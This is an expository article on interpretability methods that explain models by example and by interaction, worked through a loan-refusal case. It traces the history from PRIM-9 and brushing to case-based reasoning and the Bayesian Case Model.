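# Explaining machine learning models by interaction and by example: from visualization research to interpretability

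## What it means to explain a model by interaction or by example

A machine learning model is a rule that a computer derives from past data and then applies to new cases. It takes an input, such as a photograph or the entries on a loan form, and returns a prediction, such as the name of a bird or a decision to lend. Some models are short enough to read, but neural networks pass the input through many layers of simple arithmetic units, and a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, too many for anyone to follow. Interpretability research, which overlaps heavily with explainable AI, aims to make such models understandable. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain a model, or to present it, in terms a human can understand. They concede that explanation itself has no formal definition.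 As a working definition, an explanation is anything that helps a person understand why a model gave a certain prediction or how it behaves in general.

People often learn about an unfamiliar device by trying it out, or about an unfamiliar word by asking for examples, and a model can be explained in similar ways. An interactive explanation is one that a person can change by acting on it, for instance by editing the input. An example-based explanation consists of data instances, real or generated, rather than weights or rules. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, also include parts of instances, such as a patch cut from an image. An explanation can be both interactive and example-based, because the first term describes what a person can do with it and the second describes what it consists of. For example, a page of similar photographs is example-based,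 and adding a button that swaps in other photographs makes it interactive as well.

### A refused loan

Suppose a lender scores applicants by this rule and approves anyone who scores 0 or above:

score = 0.1 × income in thousands − 0.5 × missed payments − 3

Income and missed payments are the input variables. An applicant with an income of 35 and two missed payments scores 3.5 − 1 − 3 = −0.5, and the lender refuses her. With an income of 40, or with one missed payment instead of two, she would have scored 0 and got the loan. She does not know this because she cannot see the formula.

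The most common kind of explanation in such a case is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes a short calculation for linear rules, which multiplies each value by its coefficient and subtracts the average of that product over the data. This gives Shapley values, a widely used form of attribution. If the average applicant earns 45 and has missed one payment, the average score is 1. The refused applicant's income then contributes 3.5 − 4.5 = −1, and her missed payments contribute −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, which together account for the drop from 1 to −0.5. On a bar chart, the bar for income would be twice as long as the bar for missed payments.

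She could probably do little with that chart. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, use a similar credit refusal to show that an applicant cannot tell from the weights alone whether changing one variable would be enough, whether she must change both, or whether even both would fail. Attribution also explains the score rather than the decision. If the lender lowered its cut-off to −1, she would get the loan, but every bar would stay the same length. A variable can even have a long bar and make no difference to the decision. For example, someone with an income of 20 and five missed payments scores −3.5. Missed payments contribute −2 to that score, but wiping out all five would only raise it to −1, which is still a refusal at the original cut-off. Fernández-Loría and colleagues do not consider this a defect in attribution methods,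 whose designers set out to explain predictions, not decisions. Someone who knew the coefficients and the cut-off could work out which changes would reverse the refusal, but the bar chart shows neither.

### Kinds of example

A rejected loan applicant probably wants to know what would have changed the outcome. A counterfactual is a changed version of an input that receives a different prediction, usually the one with the smallest change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and told that £45,000 would have been enough. The lender can give this explanation without disclosing the model's internals.

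Which change is smallest depends on how distance is measured. In raw numbers, one fewer missed payment is a change of 1 and the extra income, in thousands, is a change of 5, so the missed payment is the smaller change. Dividing each variable by its typical spread, say 15 thousand for income and one for missed payments, reduces the income change to a third, which makes it the smaller one. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of measure open, and think that several varied counterfactuals will often help more than the single closest one, partly because people can change some of their circumstances, such as their job, but not others, such as a payment they have already missed.

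Counterfactual explanations have two limits. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the advice assumes the lender will still be using the same model when she reapplies. The counterfactual also describes only the lender's rule, so it doesn't show whether people who earn 40 are in fact more likely to repay than people who earn 35.

A nearest neighbour is better suited to a different question, which is what this case is like. Suppose the lender tells her about three similar past applicants, giving their incomes, missed payments and decisions but not the scores.

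| Applicant | Income (thousands) | Missed payments | Score (hidden) | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Herself | 35 | 2 | −0.5 | refused |
| A | 34 | 2 | −0.6 | refused |
| B | 37 | 2 | −0.3 | refused |
| C | 36 | 1 | 0.1 | approved |

From A and B she learns that the lender treats people like her the same way, and that earning another 2 thousand would not have got her the loan. She learns more from C, who earns less than B but got the loan. If nothing else on the form counts and extra income never hurts, the missed payment made the difference. She still cannot tell whether an income of 40 thousand would be enough, or whether one fewer missed payment would be enough at her income as well as at C's.

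Poché and colleagues warn that a neighbour with a different outcome can confuse a viewer who expects the examples to support the decision. That seems right if the lender presents C only as "someone like you". Presented as a contrast, C is the most useful of the three, and is in effect a counterfactual taken from real data. In *EUCA*, a framework for designing explanations for people without technical training, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) say that a counterfactual example must have a different prediction, while a similar example may or may not. They also note that similar examples don't show which differences matter, so viewers have to make the comparison themselves.

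The word "similar" raises a further difficulty, because applicants can be compared by what is on their forms, as in the table, or by what the model computes, which in the lender's case is the score. By score, her exact match is someone who earns 50 and has missed five payments, since both score −0.5. For neural networks, Poché and colleagues describe a method that measures distance in the last hidden layer, just before the output, so that two instances count as close when the model represents them similarly. Distances between raw inputs reflect the data more than the model. With distances inside the model, however, the viewer may not see why two instances count as alike, or may guess wrongly. For example, if two objects are both red and round, a person may think the model matched them by colour when it used shape.

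A prototype is an instance, or part of one, chosen to represent a group, and it is suited to showing what is typical. The lender might show a typical refused applicant, with an income of 25 and three missed payments. From this she can learn something about refusals in general, but not how close she came to approval. Authors differ on what makes an instance typical. For Poché and colleagues, prototypes are representative samples of a dataset or a class, and most methods select them without using the model. Jin and colleagues define a typical example as the instance that maximizes the probability of a given prediction. Taken literally, that definition would select the lender's most certain refusal, an applicant with no income and the most missed payments, who is an extreme case rather than a typical one.

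The remaining two kinds of example explain the model's parts and its origins. Suppose the lender replaced its formula with a neural network. A unit is a single neuron or channel of that network, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. To find out what a unit responds to, a researcher can run every past applicant's data through the network and look at the applicants that produce the highest activations, called the unit's top-activating examples. If they all have eight or more missed payments, the unit may well track missed payments. But if people with many missed payments also tend to have low incomes, the unit might track low income instead, and the examples alone would not show which.

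An influential training example helps explain where a prediction came from. The lender presumably fitted its coefficients to old loans. If it removed one old loan and fitted the rule again, the penalty per missed payment might fall from 0.5 to 0.4, which would move the applicant's score from −0.5 to −0.3. The influential loans are those whose removal changes the model most. Their borrowers need not resemble the applicant. A single high earner with nine missed payments who repaid in full could have a large effect on that coefficient.

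### Kinds of interaction

Suppose now that the lender gives her a screen with controls. She might select one past applicant, filter the archive to people with two missed payments, or ask for more detail. *Human-XAI Interaction*, a review of 91 publications by Chromik and Butz, describes a recommender system with a "Why?" button that opens a simple bar chart, and a further button that opens a plot comparing several recommendations. Selecting and filtering only change how the computer displays results it already has. Asking for detail usually does the same, but it can trigger a new calculation if the answer wasn't stored beforehand.

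Editing the input is different from filtering because each edit runs a new case through the model. In *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (2022), a study of tools that forecast how a business process will turn out, experts asked for both filters on the recorded cases and what-if analysis to see what a decision would lead to. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) used mock-ups in which people edited a photograph of a bird through six drop-down menus and saw how the prediction and its explanation changed. The study rightly treats these edits as counterfactuals. Any edit that flips the prediction is a counterfactual example that the person has found by hand, so explanation by interaction overlaps here with explanation by example.

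Letting the applicant edit her income with a slider can add a lot to an explanation. With missed payments fixed at two, she raises her income and the refusal changes to approval at 40 thousand. With one missed payment it changes at 35 thousand, and with none at 30 thousand. After these three passes she has worked out the lender's whole decision rule without seeing the formula. Approval requires an income of 30 thousand, plus 5 thousand for each missed payment.

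She could have found part of the answer by filtering past applicants. In a large archive, those with two missed payments, sorted by income, would switch from refused to approved near 40 thousand. In a small one, the highest refused income and the lowest approved income might be 15 thousand apart. A slider has no such gaps because it produces cases that never occurred, but it will also produce absurd ones, such as a nine-year-old with a mortgage, if age is on the form. Sliders also work less well as the number of variables grows. With fifty sliders, moving one at a time will miss effects that appear only when two move together.

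None of this alters the model, but a person can also interact with a model by correcting it. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of earlier surveys, separates inspecting an explanation from correcting it, for instance by fixing a label that the system then learns from. Chromik and Butz similarly distinguish dialogue, in which a person explores a fixed model, from control, in which she adjusts it. A loan officer who thought the penalty too harsh could halve it to 0.25, and the applicant would then score 0 and pass. So would someone with an income of 40 and four missed payments, who scored −1 under the old rule. Any explanation written before the change would then be out of date.

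### Testing an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests by how much of the real situation they keep. The most demanding tests have experts do their actual task, less demanding ones give lay people a simplified task, and some use no people and measure a proxy such as the number of rules in a model. One of the tasks they name for human subjects is forward simulation, in which a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is right. After using the slider, the applicant could predict the model's decision for a stranger with an income of 42 and three missed payments. The correct answer is "refused" because the score is −0.3, even if the stranger would have repaid in full.

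A test needs a comparison group that gets no explanation, because if the lender refuses nine people in ten, a participant who always answers "refused" will score 90% without understanding anything. The test must also not reveal the answer. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) withheld the model's classification in all 20 of its test trials so that participants could not copy it. In the related task of counterfactual simulation, Doshi-Velez and Kim ask what must change to produce a desired output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reverses this task by showing people an altered input and asking them to predict the model's behaviour.

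A person who can predict every decision of the lender's rule may still not know who will repay. When people work with a model, the usual measure is therefore how accurate the person is with the model, judged against real outcomes and compared with the accuracy of each alone. This measure is easy to misread because, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) observes, the same gain can come from accepting correct advice more often or from telling correct advice from incorrect. Suppose a loan officer judges 100 applications with a model that is right on 80 of them, and she takes the opposite decision whenever she rejects its advice.

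| Condition | Correct advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Explanation X | 75 | 15 | 80 |
| Explanation Y | 65 | 5 | 80 |

X and Y raise accuracy by the same amount. But X makes her more willing to accept any output from the model, and she now accepts 15 of its 20 mistakes. Accepting a model's output when it is wrong is called overreliance, and it shows up only in the column for wrong advice. This could happen in practice, since *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites earlier work in which people who saw explanations sometimes deferred blindly.

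The easiest way to measure understanding is to ask people whether they understand. But people can feel they understand an explanation when they don't. Chromik and Butz cite an experiment in which even explanations with no content raised people's sense of understanding. A rating scale doesn't require people to test their understanding on a new case, where they would discover a gap. An applicant who saw only A and B might sincerely report that she understood the refusal and still guess wrong about an income of 40.

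## Interactive graphics and the first views of learned models, 1974 to 2007

Interactive graphics were first used to study data and only later to study models. The original problem was how to see a table with nine columns, since a scatterplot shows only two at a time and a printed one can't be changed. In 1972 the statistician John Tukey spent four months at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, where he helped build PRIM-9, a program that let the viewer keep changing the picture. The name stands for picturing, rotation, isolation and masking in up to nine dimensions. Friedman and Stuetzle, in *John W. Tukey's Work on Interactive Graphics*, call it the first program to use interactive, dynamic graphics on data with many variables. They also recall that the display facility cost several million dollars and that many people at the laboratory despised it because it used so much of their shared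 computing power.

### Rotation in PRIM-9

A PRIM-9 user could press buttons to step through scatterplots of all 36 pairs of nine variables. In *PRIM-9*, Fisherkeller, Friedman and Tukey (1974) considered this useful but not enough, because the most informative view may lie at an angle to the original axes, and users rarely know in advance which angle they want. Rotation lets them change the angle until they find it.

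Suppose six points belong to two groups, and each point has a visible coordinate x and a hidden coordinate z. Group A lies at (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4), and group B at (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3). On x alone the groups overlap, since A runs from 1 to 3 and B from 2 to 4. They overlap on z too. Rotating x against z by an angle θ replaces the visible coordinate with

x′ = x cos θ − z sin θ

At 45 degrees, every point in A is at −0.71 and every point in B is at 0.71, so a gap separates the groups. A plot of x against z would also have shown this gap, but a gap that depends on three or more variables may not appear in any of the 36 plots.

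When the data start to rotate, each point moves across the screen at a speed proportional to its hidden coordinate, and viewers see the differences in speed as depth. Fisherkeller and colleagues had a "strong feeling" that motion worked better than stereoscopic images, colour or flicker. They based that judgement on using the system and did not compare groups of users. They also concluded that the success of such a program can depend on the details of its controls. In PRIM-9 one button drove the rotation, slowly at first and then faster. A user who overshot a good view let go and pressed again, which turned the data back at the slowest speed.

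Masking hides every point outside a chosen range of some variable. As the user slides a narrow range along an unplotted variable, points appear and vanish, and their positions show how that variable relates to the two plotted ones. Isolation keeps a chosen set of points for further study, and the set stays the same as the data rotate. Points can move in and out of a mask during rotation because a mask is a region of space.

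With these operations a person could already build a classifier by hand. Fisherkeller and colleagues describe a user who starts with two known classes and rotates the coordinates until the classes overlap as much as possible on all but the first. The first coordinate is then the best single direction for telling the classes apart, because the rotations have removed the difference between them from the other coordinates. If no single direction separates the classes, the user can cut off a piece of one class, isolate the remaining points and start rotating again.

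Friedman and Stuetzle report that PRIM-9 users grew tired and frustrated when interesting views were slow to appear. After watching how people searched, the PRIM-9 team wrote projection pursuit, an algorithm that searches in much the same way. It scores each view by how much structure the points show, then adjusts the view until the score reaches a local maximum. Friedman and Stuetzle later extended the idea to regression, and they describe the result as a precursor to neural networks.

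### Brushing, sliders and the order of looking

PRIM-9 showed one scatterplot at a time. Becker and Cleveland, in *Brushing Scatterplots* (1987), filled the screen with a plot for every pair of variables and linked them. The user drags a rectangle, called the brush, over points in one plot to highlight the corresponding points in all the others. In the lender's archive, someone might brush the lowest incomes in a plot of income against age. If those applicants appear high in the plot of missed payments against age, low earners tend to have missed more payments. Dragging the brush toward higher incomes shows how the pattern changes. Friedman and Stuetzle regard masking as a precursor of brushing. The main advantage of brushing over masking is that it leaves the other points in place, so the user can compare the selected applicants with everyone else.

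In the early 1990s Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and his colleagues developed dynamic queries, which replace typed database queries with sliders. Their HomeFinder showed homes for sale as dots on a map, and moving the price slider immediately removed or restored dots. Williamson and Shneiderman (1992) tested it on eighteen undergraduates, who found suitable homes significantly faster than with a natural-language system or a paper listing. The test measured search speed but not how well participants understood the housing market. However, someone who moves the price slider through its range sees where the cheap homes cluster, which a list of matches would not show.

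Shneiderman summarized his advice to designers in *The Eyes Have It* (1996) as "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand." He printed the line ten times, once for each project in which he had rediscovered it. The advice therefore rests on design experience, but the order also makes sense because people can't sensibly filter data until they know roughly what it contains.

However, an overview of ten million records may be a solid blot. Visual analytics, a research programme that took shape around 2005, combines interactive graphics with automated analysis for such cases. Keim and colleagues (2008) proposed analysing the data first, then showing what is important, and only then letting the user zoom, filter and ask for details.

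By 2007 there were many interaction techniques. In *Toward a Deeper Understanding of the Role of Interaction in Information Visualization* (2007), Yi, Kang, Stasko and Jacko sorted them into seven categories by what the user wants to achieve. These categories apply to the lender's archive as follows.

| Category | What the user wants | Example in the loan archive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Select | Keep track of an item | Mark one applicant |
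| Explore | See something else | Pan to another part of the plot |
| Reconfigure | See a different arrangement | Put age on the horizontal axis |
| Encode | See a different representation | Colour the points by decision |
| Abstract or elaborate | See less or more detail | Open one applicant's full form |
| Filter | See only items that meet a condition | Show those with two missed payments |
| Connect | See related items | Brush points across linked plots |

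All seven categories cover ways of viewing existing data. They don't include editing an input, as the applicant did with her income slider, because that requires a model underlying the display.

### Learned models on the screen

MineSet, a data-mining package from the computer maker Silicon Graphics, had such a model in the 1990s. Barry Becker, Kohavi and Sommerfield describe its viewer in *Visualizing the Simple Bayesian Classifier*. The classifier, also called naive Bayes, treats the input variables as independent within each class, so it can multiply a separate probability for each of them. Suppose half of past applicants were refused. Low income occurs among 60% of the refused and 20% of the approved, and two missed payments among 30% and 10%. For an applicant with both, the model compares

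refused: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09

approved: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01

and gives a 90% probability of refusal. The viewer drew a small pie chart for every value of every variable, and when the user picked a set of values it showed the combined probability. If high income occurs among 10% of the refused and 40% of the approved, then switching her income to high lowers the probability to 43%. The prediction flips, so the user has found a counterfactual. The pies also leave very little out, because in this model each variable contributes the same factor whatever the others are.

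A support vector machine, in its simplest form, separates two classes with a flat boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. The boundary depends only on the support vectors, which are the training cases at the edge of the gap or on the wrong side of that edge. With more than three variables, people cannot see the boundary directly. Caragea, Cook and Honavar (2001) used tours, which are smooth sequences of projections much like those a PRIM-9 user produced by rotating. In most projections the classes overlap, but in some the boundary appears edge-on as a line between them. The user can then turn one variable out of the view. If the classes stay apart, that variable is not needed to separate them. A tour that highlights the support vectors is also a form of example-based explanation, since it shows which training cases determine the boundary.

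In *Interactive machine learning*, Ware, Frank and colleagues (2001) went further and let the user build the model in place of a learning algorithm. The models were decision trees, which classify a case by putting it through a series of tests. In *userClassifier*, Ware describes how a person builds one. The program shows the training cases as points on a scatterplot of two input variables that the user chooses. The user draws a polygon around some of the points, and the cases inside go down one branch of the tree while the rest go down the other. The user then repeats this on each branch or lets an algorithm take over.

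The study compared the resulting trees with those of standard learning algorithms on real data. Users built accurate classifiers, even without knowing the domain, when a few variables were enough for good predictions. The algorithms did better when the classes depended on many variables acting together. The display makes this roughly what one would expect, because 20 variables make 190 possible scatterplots and the user has to choose among them again at every branch. In an artificial example, a user with domain knowledge built a much more accurate model than the algorithms did.

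Only five people took part, as Estivill-Castro, Gilmore and Hexel point out in *Interpretable Decisions Trees via Human-in-the-Loop-Learning* (2022). That is enough to show that people can sometimes match an algorithm, but far too few to estimate how often. *Constructing Explainable Classifiers from the Start* (2022) describes a later evaluation of the same program with 50 university students who had completed seven weeks of material on machine learning. The evaluation confirmed several faults in the interface, including that the program suggested no splits and that users could not see the tree while drawing on the scatterplot. Ware's group had partly anticipated this in their 2000 working paper, which named a symbiosis between user and algorithm as the future challenge. Estivill-Castro and colleagues built a newer system in which the computer proposes a split and the user accepts or changes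 it.

A tree's accuracy doesn't measure how well its builder understands it. Ware and colleagues argue that small trees built by experts will generally be more intelligible than those built automatically. This is plausible, since the expert chose every test, but a person can draw twenty polygons while building a tree and remember few of them afterwards.

Fails and Olsen, in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), had the computer build the decision tree from examples supplied by the user. Their program, Crayons, trains a classifier that assigns each pixel of an image to one of two classes. To find hands, a user paints over part of a hand and part of the background. The program trains a classifier within seconds and displays its output over the image. If it has marked a wooden door as skin, the user paints the door as background and trains again. University of Cambridge's *IWML Lecture 5* describes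 such systems as generally automating nearly everything except the provision of training data, so that people with no knowledge of machine learning can use them. In the conventional workflow, skilled practitioners build the model, and domain experts have little involvement, as Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues observe in *Power to the People* (2014). The user of Crayons can see where the classifier goes wrong, but not why. The door's colour is a likely reason, and the user could test this by painting another brown object.

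*Opening the Black Box* (Tzeng and Ma, 2005) presents visualizations of neural networks. A diagram that draws each unit as a dot and each weight as a line soon becomes illegible, since two layers of 50 units already need 2,500 lines. It can also mislead, because a large weight has no effect on a prediction if the unit that feeds it has an activation of zero. Tzeng and Ma therefore made their views depend on the data passing through the network as well as on its weights. They report that the views helped them design more efficient networks and use networks for classification, but this evidence comes from their own experience with networks that were tiny by later standards.

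### Does acting on a picture improve understanding?

The case for interaction runs roughly as follows:

1. A person studying a dataset or a model forms guesses about it.
2. Acting on the picture tests a guess, because the guess implies what should appear next.
3. An interactive display answers at once, so the person can test many guesses.
4. When a guess fails, the person revises it.

If all four hold, people who can interact with a picture should form a more accurate mental model (a working idea of how the thing behaves) than people who see a fixed picture.

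The first premise is the safest. Tukey valued pictures because they raise "questions you had forgotten to ask", as Friedman and Stuetzle quote him. The second holds only some of the time, because people often rotate the data just to see what happens, which may lead to a discovery but doesn't test anything. The third depends on engineering. PRIM-9's designers put great effort into one button, and Crayons would be much less useful if each round of training took an hour.

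The fourth premise is the weakest, because people find out that a guess is wrong only if they run a test that could refute it. Suppose the refused applicant believes that only income matters. She raises her income on the slider, the decision changes at 40 thousand, and she becomes more confident in her mistaken belief. Moving the other slider would have shown her the mistake, but she has no reason to move it if she thinks only income matters.

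Looking at many views also makes an analyst more likely to mistake noise for a pattern. If each of PRIM-9's 36 scatterplots had a 5% chance of showing a convincing pattern by accident, and the plots were independent, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.95³⁶, or about 84%. Projection pursuit increases this risk because it searches for the most striking view among infinitely many.

Tukey's answer was to limit exploration to learning "what seems to be" and leave confirmation to a separate step. For a classifier that step is straightforward. Testing the tree on data the user never saw will expose a polygon drawn around a chance cluster, because it will do badly on the new cases. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009) proposed a check for plots in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*. They hide the real plot among, say, 19 plots of data with the suspected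 pattern removed, for instance by shuffling one variable. A viewer who has not seen the data picks the plot that stands out. If there is no real pattern, the chance of picking the real plot is 1 in 20. The danger of finding chance patterns is especially clear in the support vector machine tours, which Cook had also worked on. Someone who has searched hundreds of projections must search the shuffled data just as hard for the comparison to be fair.

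Sampling noise is less of a problem when a person probes a fixed model instead of a dataset. If the lender's rule approves an applicant at 40 thousand and refuses her at 39, it will do so every time. One-sided testing remains a problem, and visualization researchers had fewer remedies for it. An overview helps somewhat because it shows cases the user would not have asked for, and projection pursuit can find a view that nobody had in mind, but neither makes a confident user try the other slider. Researchers tested whether people do so mostly from 2019 onward, in experiments on explanations of learned models.

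## From case-based reasoning to prototype networks, 1978 to 2019

A well-chosen example can show a person a case she would not have thought to try with a slider. Psychologists in the 1970s disagreed about how people use examples, which partly determines which examples are well chosen. Eleanor Rosch found that people consider some members of a category better examples than others. For instance, they consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. In *Bayesian Patchworks*, Moghaddass and Rudin (2018) trace prototype theory to her work and summarize it as the view that people tend to represent a category by one specific member.

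In 1978 Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed that people need no such central member. In their exemplar model, a person compares a new item with every member she remembers and favours the category with the greater total similarity. They tested this with two small categories whose members had four properties, each with two possible values, written here as 1 and 0:

A: 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111

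B: 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000

The prototype of A is 1111. Someone who compares items with that prototype should find 1110 easier to learn than 1010, because 1110 shares more properties with it. But 1110 differs from two members of B by only one property, while 1010 differs from every member of B by at least two. In the exemplar model, each mismatch multiplies the similarity by a number below 1. If that number is 0.2, the model assigns 1010 to A with a probability of 92%, and 1110 with only 76%. People did find 1010 easier to learn. Critics later objected that nine items are few enough to memorize, which favours the exemplar model.

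The disagreement matters for explanation because a single typical case may leave out what people need to know about cases near the boundary. But the first example-based explanations were based mostly on other research.

### Explaining a prediction by a past case

In case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a system solves a new problem by finding a similar solved one and adapting its solution. Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015) write in *The Bayesian Case Model* that the main inspiration for case-based reasoning was research on how people make decisions. They cite studies of skilled fire officers, who match a new situation to a typical one in which they know what usually works.

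A simple system of this kind scores how similar two cases are on each variable, from 0 to 1, and takes a weighted average. Suppose incomes in the lender's archive span 100 thousand, missed payments span 10, and the two variables have equal weight. The refused applicant, with an income of 35 thousand and two missed payments, has a similarity of 0.995 to A (34 thousand and two), 0.99 to B (37 thousand and two) and 0.945 to C (36 thousand and one). The system predicts a refusal because A, the most similar case, was refused. It can show her A as the reason, and unlike an explanation added afterwards, A is the case the system used to make the prediction.

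The nearest case may still be a poor explanation. If shown A, she could reply that A earned less than she does. B supports the refusal better because B earned more and was refused anyway. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, argue that a system should choose cases for how useful they are as explanations. They add that even when a case is well chosen, users may not see why it is relevant.

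Most models do not predict by looking up cases. Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, showed how to explain their predictions with cases anyway, by retrieving the training cases that are closest according to the trained model. With a decision tree, for example, two patients could count as similar if they pass the same tests and end up in the same leaf. This is the same idea as comparing instances in a network's last hidden layer, and it can be just as hard to see why two cases count as similar. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, described a system that first estimates which variables matter to the model near the case in question, then retrieves past cases that are similar on those variables.

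In 2003 Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey tested whether people find explanations by example convincing. They built a case-based system that predicted blood-alcohol levels and compared its explanations with rules. People found the cases significantly more convincing. Kim, Rudin and Shah cite the result as evidence that example cases give users more confidence than a rule or the prediction alone. Nugent and Cunningham limit the claim to some domains.

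User confidence is also a doubtful goal, because it can lead to overreliance. Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle (2005) make a similar point in the title of a follow-up, *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right*. In *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, Doyle and Cunningham describe a test closer to real use, in a clinic, of a system that advised on patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection. The system showed precedent cases, a text explaining their relevance, and an estimate of its confidence. Practitioners found the system more useful with this explanation, but because the explanation had three parts, the result does not show how much the cases contributed.

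### The Bayesian Case Model

A case-based system needs past cases that already have solutions, and it doesn't summarize the archive. The Bayesian Case Model, which Kim developed at MIT with Rudin and Shah, is meant to address both limitations. It sorts unlabelled data into clusters and explains each cluster with one real data point, its prototype, and a mask marking which of the prototype's variables matter. The mask is useful because many of a prototype's properties are incidental. For example, if a moviegoer is the prototype for a cluster of horror fans, her taste in cartoons is irrelevant.

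The model is generative, which means that it describes a process that could have produced the data. The analyst fixes the number of clusters in advance, and the process then runs as follows:

1. For each cluster, pick one of the data points at random as its prototype.
2. For each variable in each cluster, toss a biased coin to decide whether the variable is important there. The results form the mask.
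3. For each variable in each cluster, draw a set of probabilities for its possible values. If the variable is important, these strongly favour the prototype's value.
4. For each data point, draw a set of mixing weights over the clusters. Then, for each of its variables, pick a cluster according to those weights and draw a value from that cluster's probabilities.

The last step lets a single data point combine parts of several prototypes, such as one moviegoer's horror films and another's action films.

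Step 3 does most of the work. It uses a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. The user gives it one positive weight for each possible value, and the expected probability of a value is its weight divided by the total. In the Bayesian Case Model, the weight of value v is

g(v) = λ(1 + c) if the variable is important and v is the prototype's value

g(v) = λ otherwise

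where λ is a base weight and c is the copy strength. Kim and colleagues used λ = 1 and c = 50. Suppose the variable is colour, with three possible values, and the prototype is green. If colour is important, the weights are 51, 1 and 1, so a member of the cluster is green with an expected probability of 51/53, or about 96%. If colour is unimportant, the weights are 1, 1 and 1, and the probability is 1/3. The copy strength acts like 50 imaginary cluster members that all share the prototype's colour.

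Only the data are known, so the program must infer the prototypes, masks and clusters from them. It uses Gibbs sampling, which starts from a random guess and repeatedly redraws one unknown at a time, choosing each option with probability proportional to how well it fits the data and the current values of the other unknowns. Suppose ten colour values currently belong to the cluster and all ten are green. They are about 46 times more likely if colour is important than if it is not, so the program will almost certainly mark colour as important. If five are green and five are red, they are about 470 times less likely if colour is important, so the program will almost certainly leave it unmarked. A variable therefore stays in the mask only if most cluster members share the prototype's value for it.

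On a set of recipes, the model found a chili cluster. The prototype was a real recipe with ten ingredients, including garlic, onion and salt, but the cluster's mask marked only beer, chili powder and tomato. On handwritten digits, the masks often marked places with no ink. This makes sense because the empty area on the left of a 7 distinguishes it from a 9, which has part of its loop there.

Kim and colleagues compared the Bayesian Case Model with latent Dirichlet allocation, a widely used topic model that describes each cluster by a list of probabilities. When they used each model's clusters to classify digits, accuracy was similar, at 77% for the Bayesian Case Model on a small sample and 76% for the topic model on the full dataset. Choosing real data points as prototypes therefore seems to have reduced accuracy little, if at all, on this task.

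#### The recipe experiment

To test whether the prototypes helped people, Kim and colleagues gave 24 participants 16 recipes each, for a total of 384 questions. Participants saw only a recipe's ingredients, not its name or instructions, and assigned it to one of four to six clusters. For half of the questions, the researchers described each cluster by listing its prototype's ingredients, and for the other half, they listed the topic model's top ingredients for the cluster. Both lists were the same length, and half of the participants saw the prototypes first.

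Participants were right 85.9% of the time with prototypes and 71.3% of the time with the topic model's lists, or about 165 and 137 answers out of 192. Guessing would have scored 25% at most. The time per question did not differ significantly. The reported test statistic matches a calculation that treats all 384 answers as independent, although each person gave 16 of them, so the exact significance level deserves little weight, but the gap in accuracy is large.

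This may be because a prototype is a recipe that someone actually cooked, while a list of individually likely ingredients may mix several dishes. Kim and colleagues did not show the masks, so the masks cannot have contributed. The experiment therefore tested half of the model's explanation, and it does not show whether marking beer, chili powder and tomato would have helped further or distracted people from the dish as a whole.

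The experiment also tested understanding of the data more than understanding of the model. The correct answers were the clusters that both models had assigned, and these matched the labels that Kim and an independent analyst gave by hand. Someone who recognized a chili could therefore answer correctly without knowing how the model grouped recipes. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the two conditions, because participants could use their knowledge of cooking in both. But testing whether people understood the model would require recipes that it put in a surprising cluster.

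In questionnaires, participants expressed no significant preference for either format, and Kim and colleagues infer that they did not realize how much better they did with prototypes. If people can do much better with an explanation without noticing, their ratings are a poor guide to how much it helped. This is a reason for caution about the tests of the previous decade, which measured users' confidence or how useful they found an explanation.

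Kim and colleagues justify the use of examples by citing research on problem solving, the studies of fire officers and the 2003 user test. They cite neither Rosch nor Medin and Schaffer, so their work may resemble the psychology of categories but does not explicitly draw on it. Rudin's later paper with Moghaddass does cite Rosch, and it replaces the fixed prototypes with a separate set of past patients, called neighbours, for each new patient. Each neighbour counts only for certain variables. For example, a patient with a heart condition and a sports injury might resemble one neighbour on heart variables and another on knee variables. Each neighbour who counts for a variable adds weight to his own value of it, and all the neighbours vote on the diagnosis. This is closer to the exemplar model than to prototype theory, although Moghaddass and Rudin do not describe it that way.

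### Letting users change the prototypes

A dataset can often be grouped in several equally good ways. A shop could group its customers by what they buy or by where they live, and the data alone isn't enough to determine which is more useful. So Kim, Glassman and colleagues (2015), in *iBCM*, made the Bayesian Case Model interactive. They object that the earlier interactive cluster visualizations they survey either leave the clusters unchanged or require users to know machine learning. In iBCM, users work directly with examples, and can make any item a cluster's prototype and mark any of its variables as important or unimportant.

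After each change, the program asks whether the user is "somewhat confident" or "very confident". If she is very confident, it sets the mask to what she chose. If she is somewhat confident that a variable is important, it multiplies the variable's prior probability of being important, which starts at 0.8, by a constant above 1 and caps the result at 1. A constant of 1.1 would give 0.88, so the data could still outweigh her choice. With a constant of 1.25 or more, the probability would reach 1 and the two levels of confidence would have the same effect.

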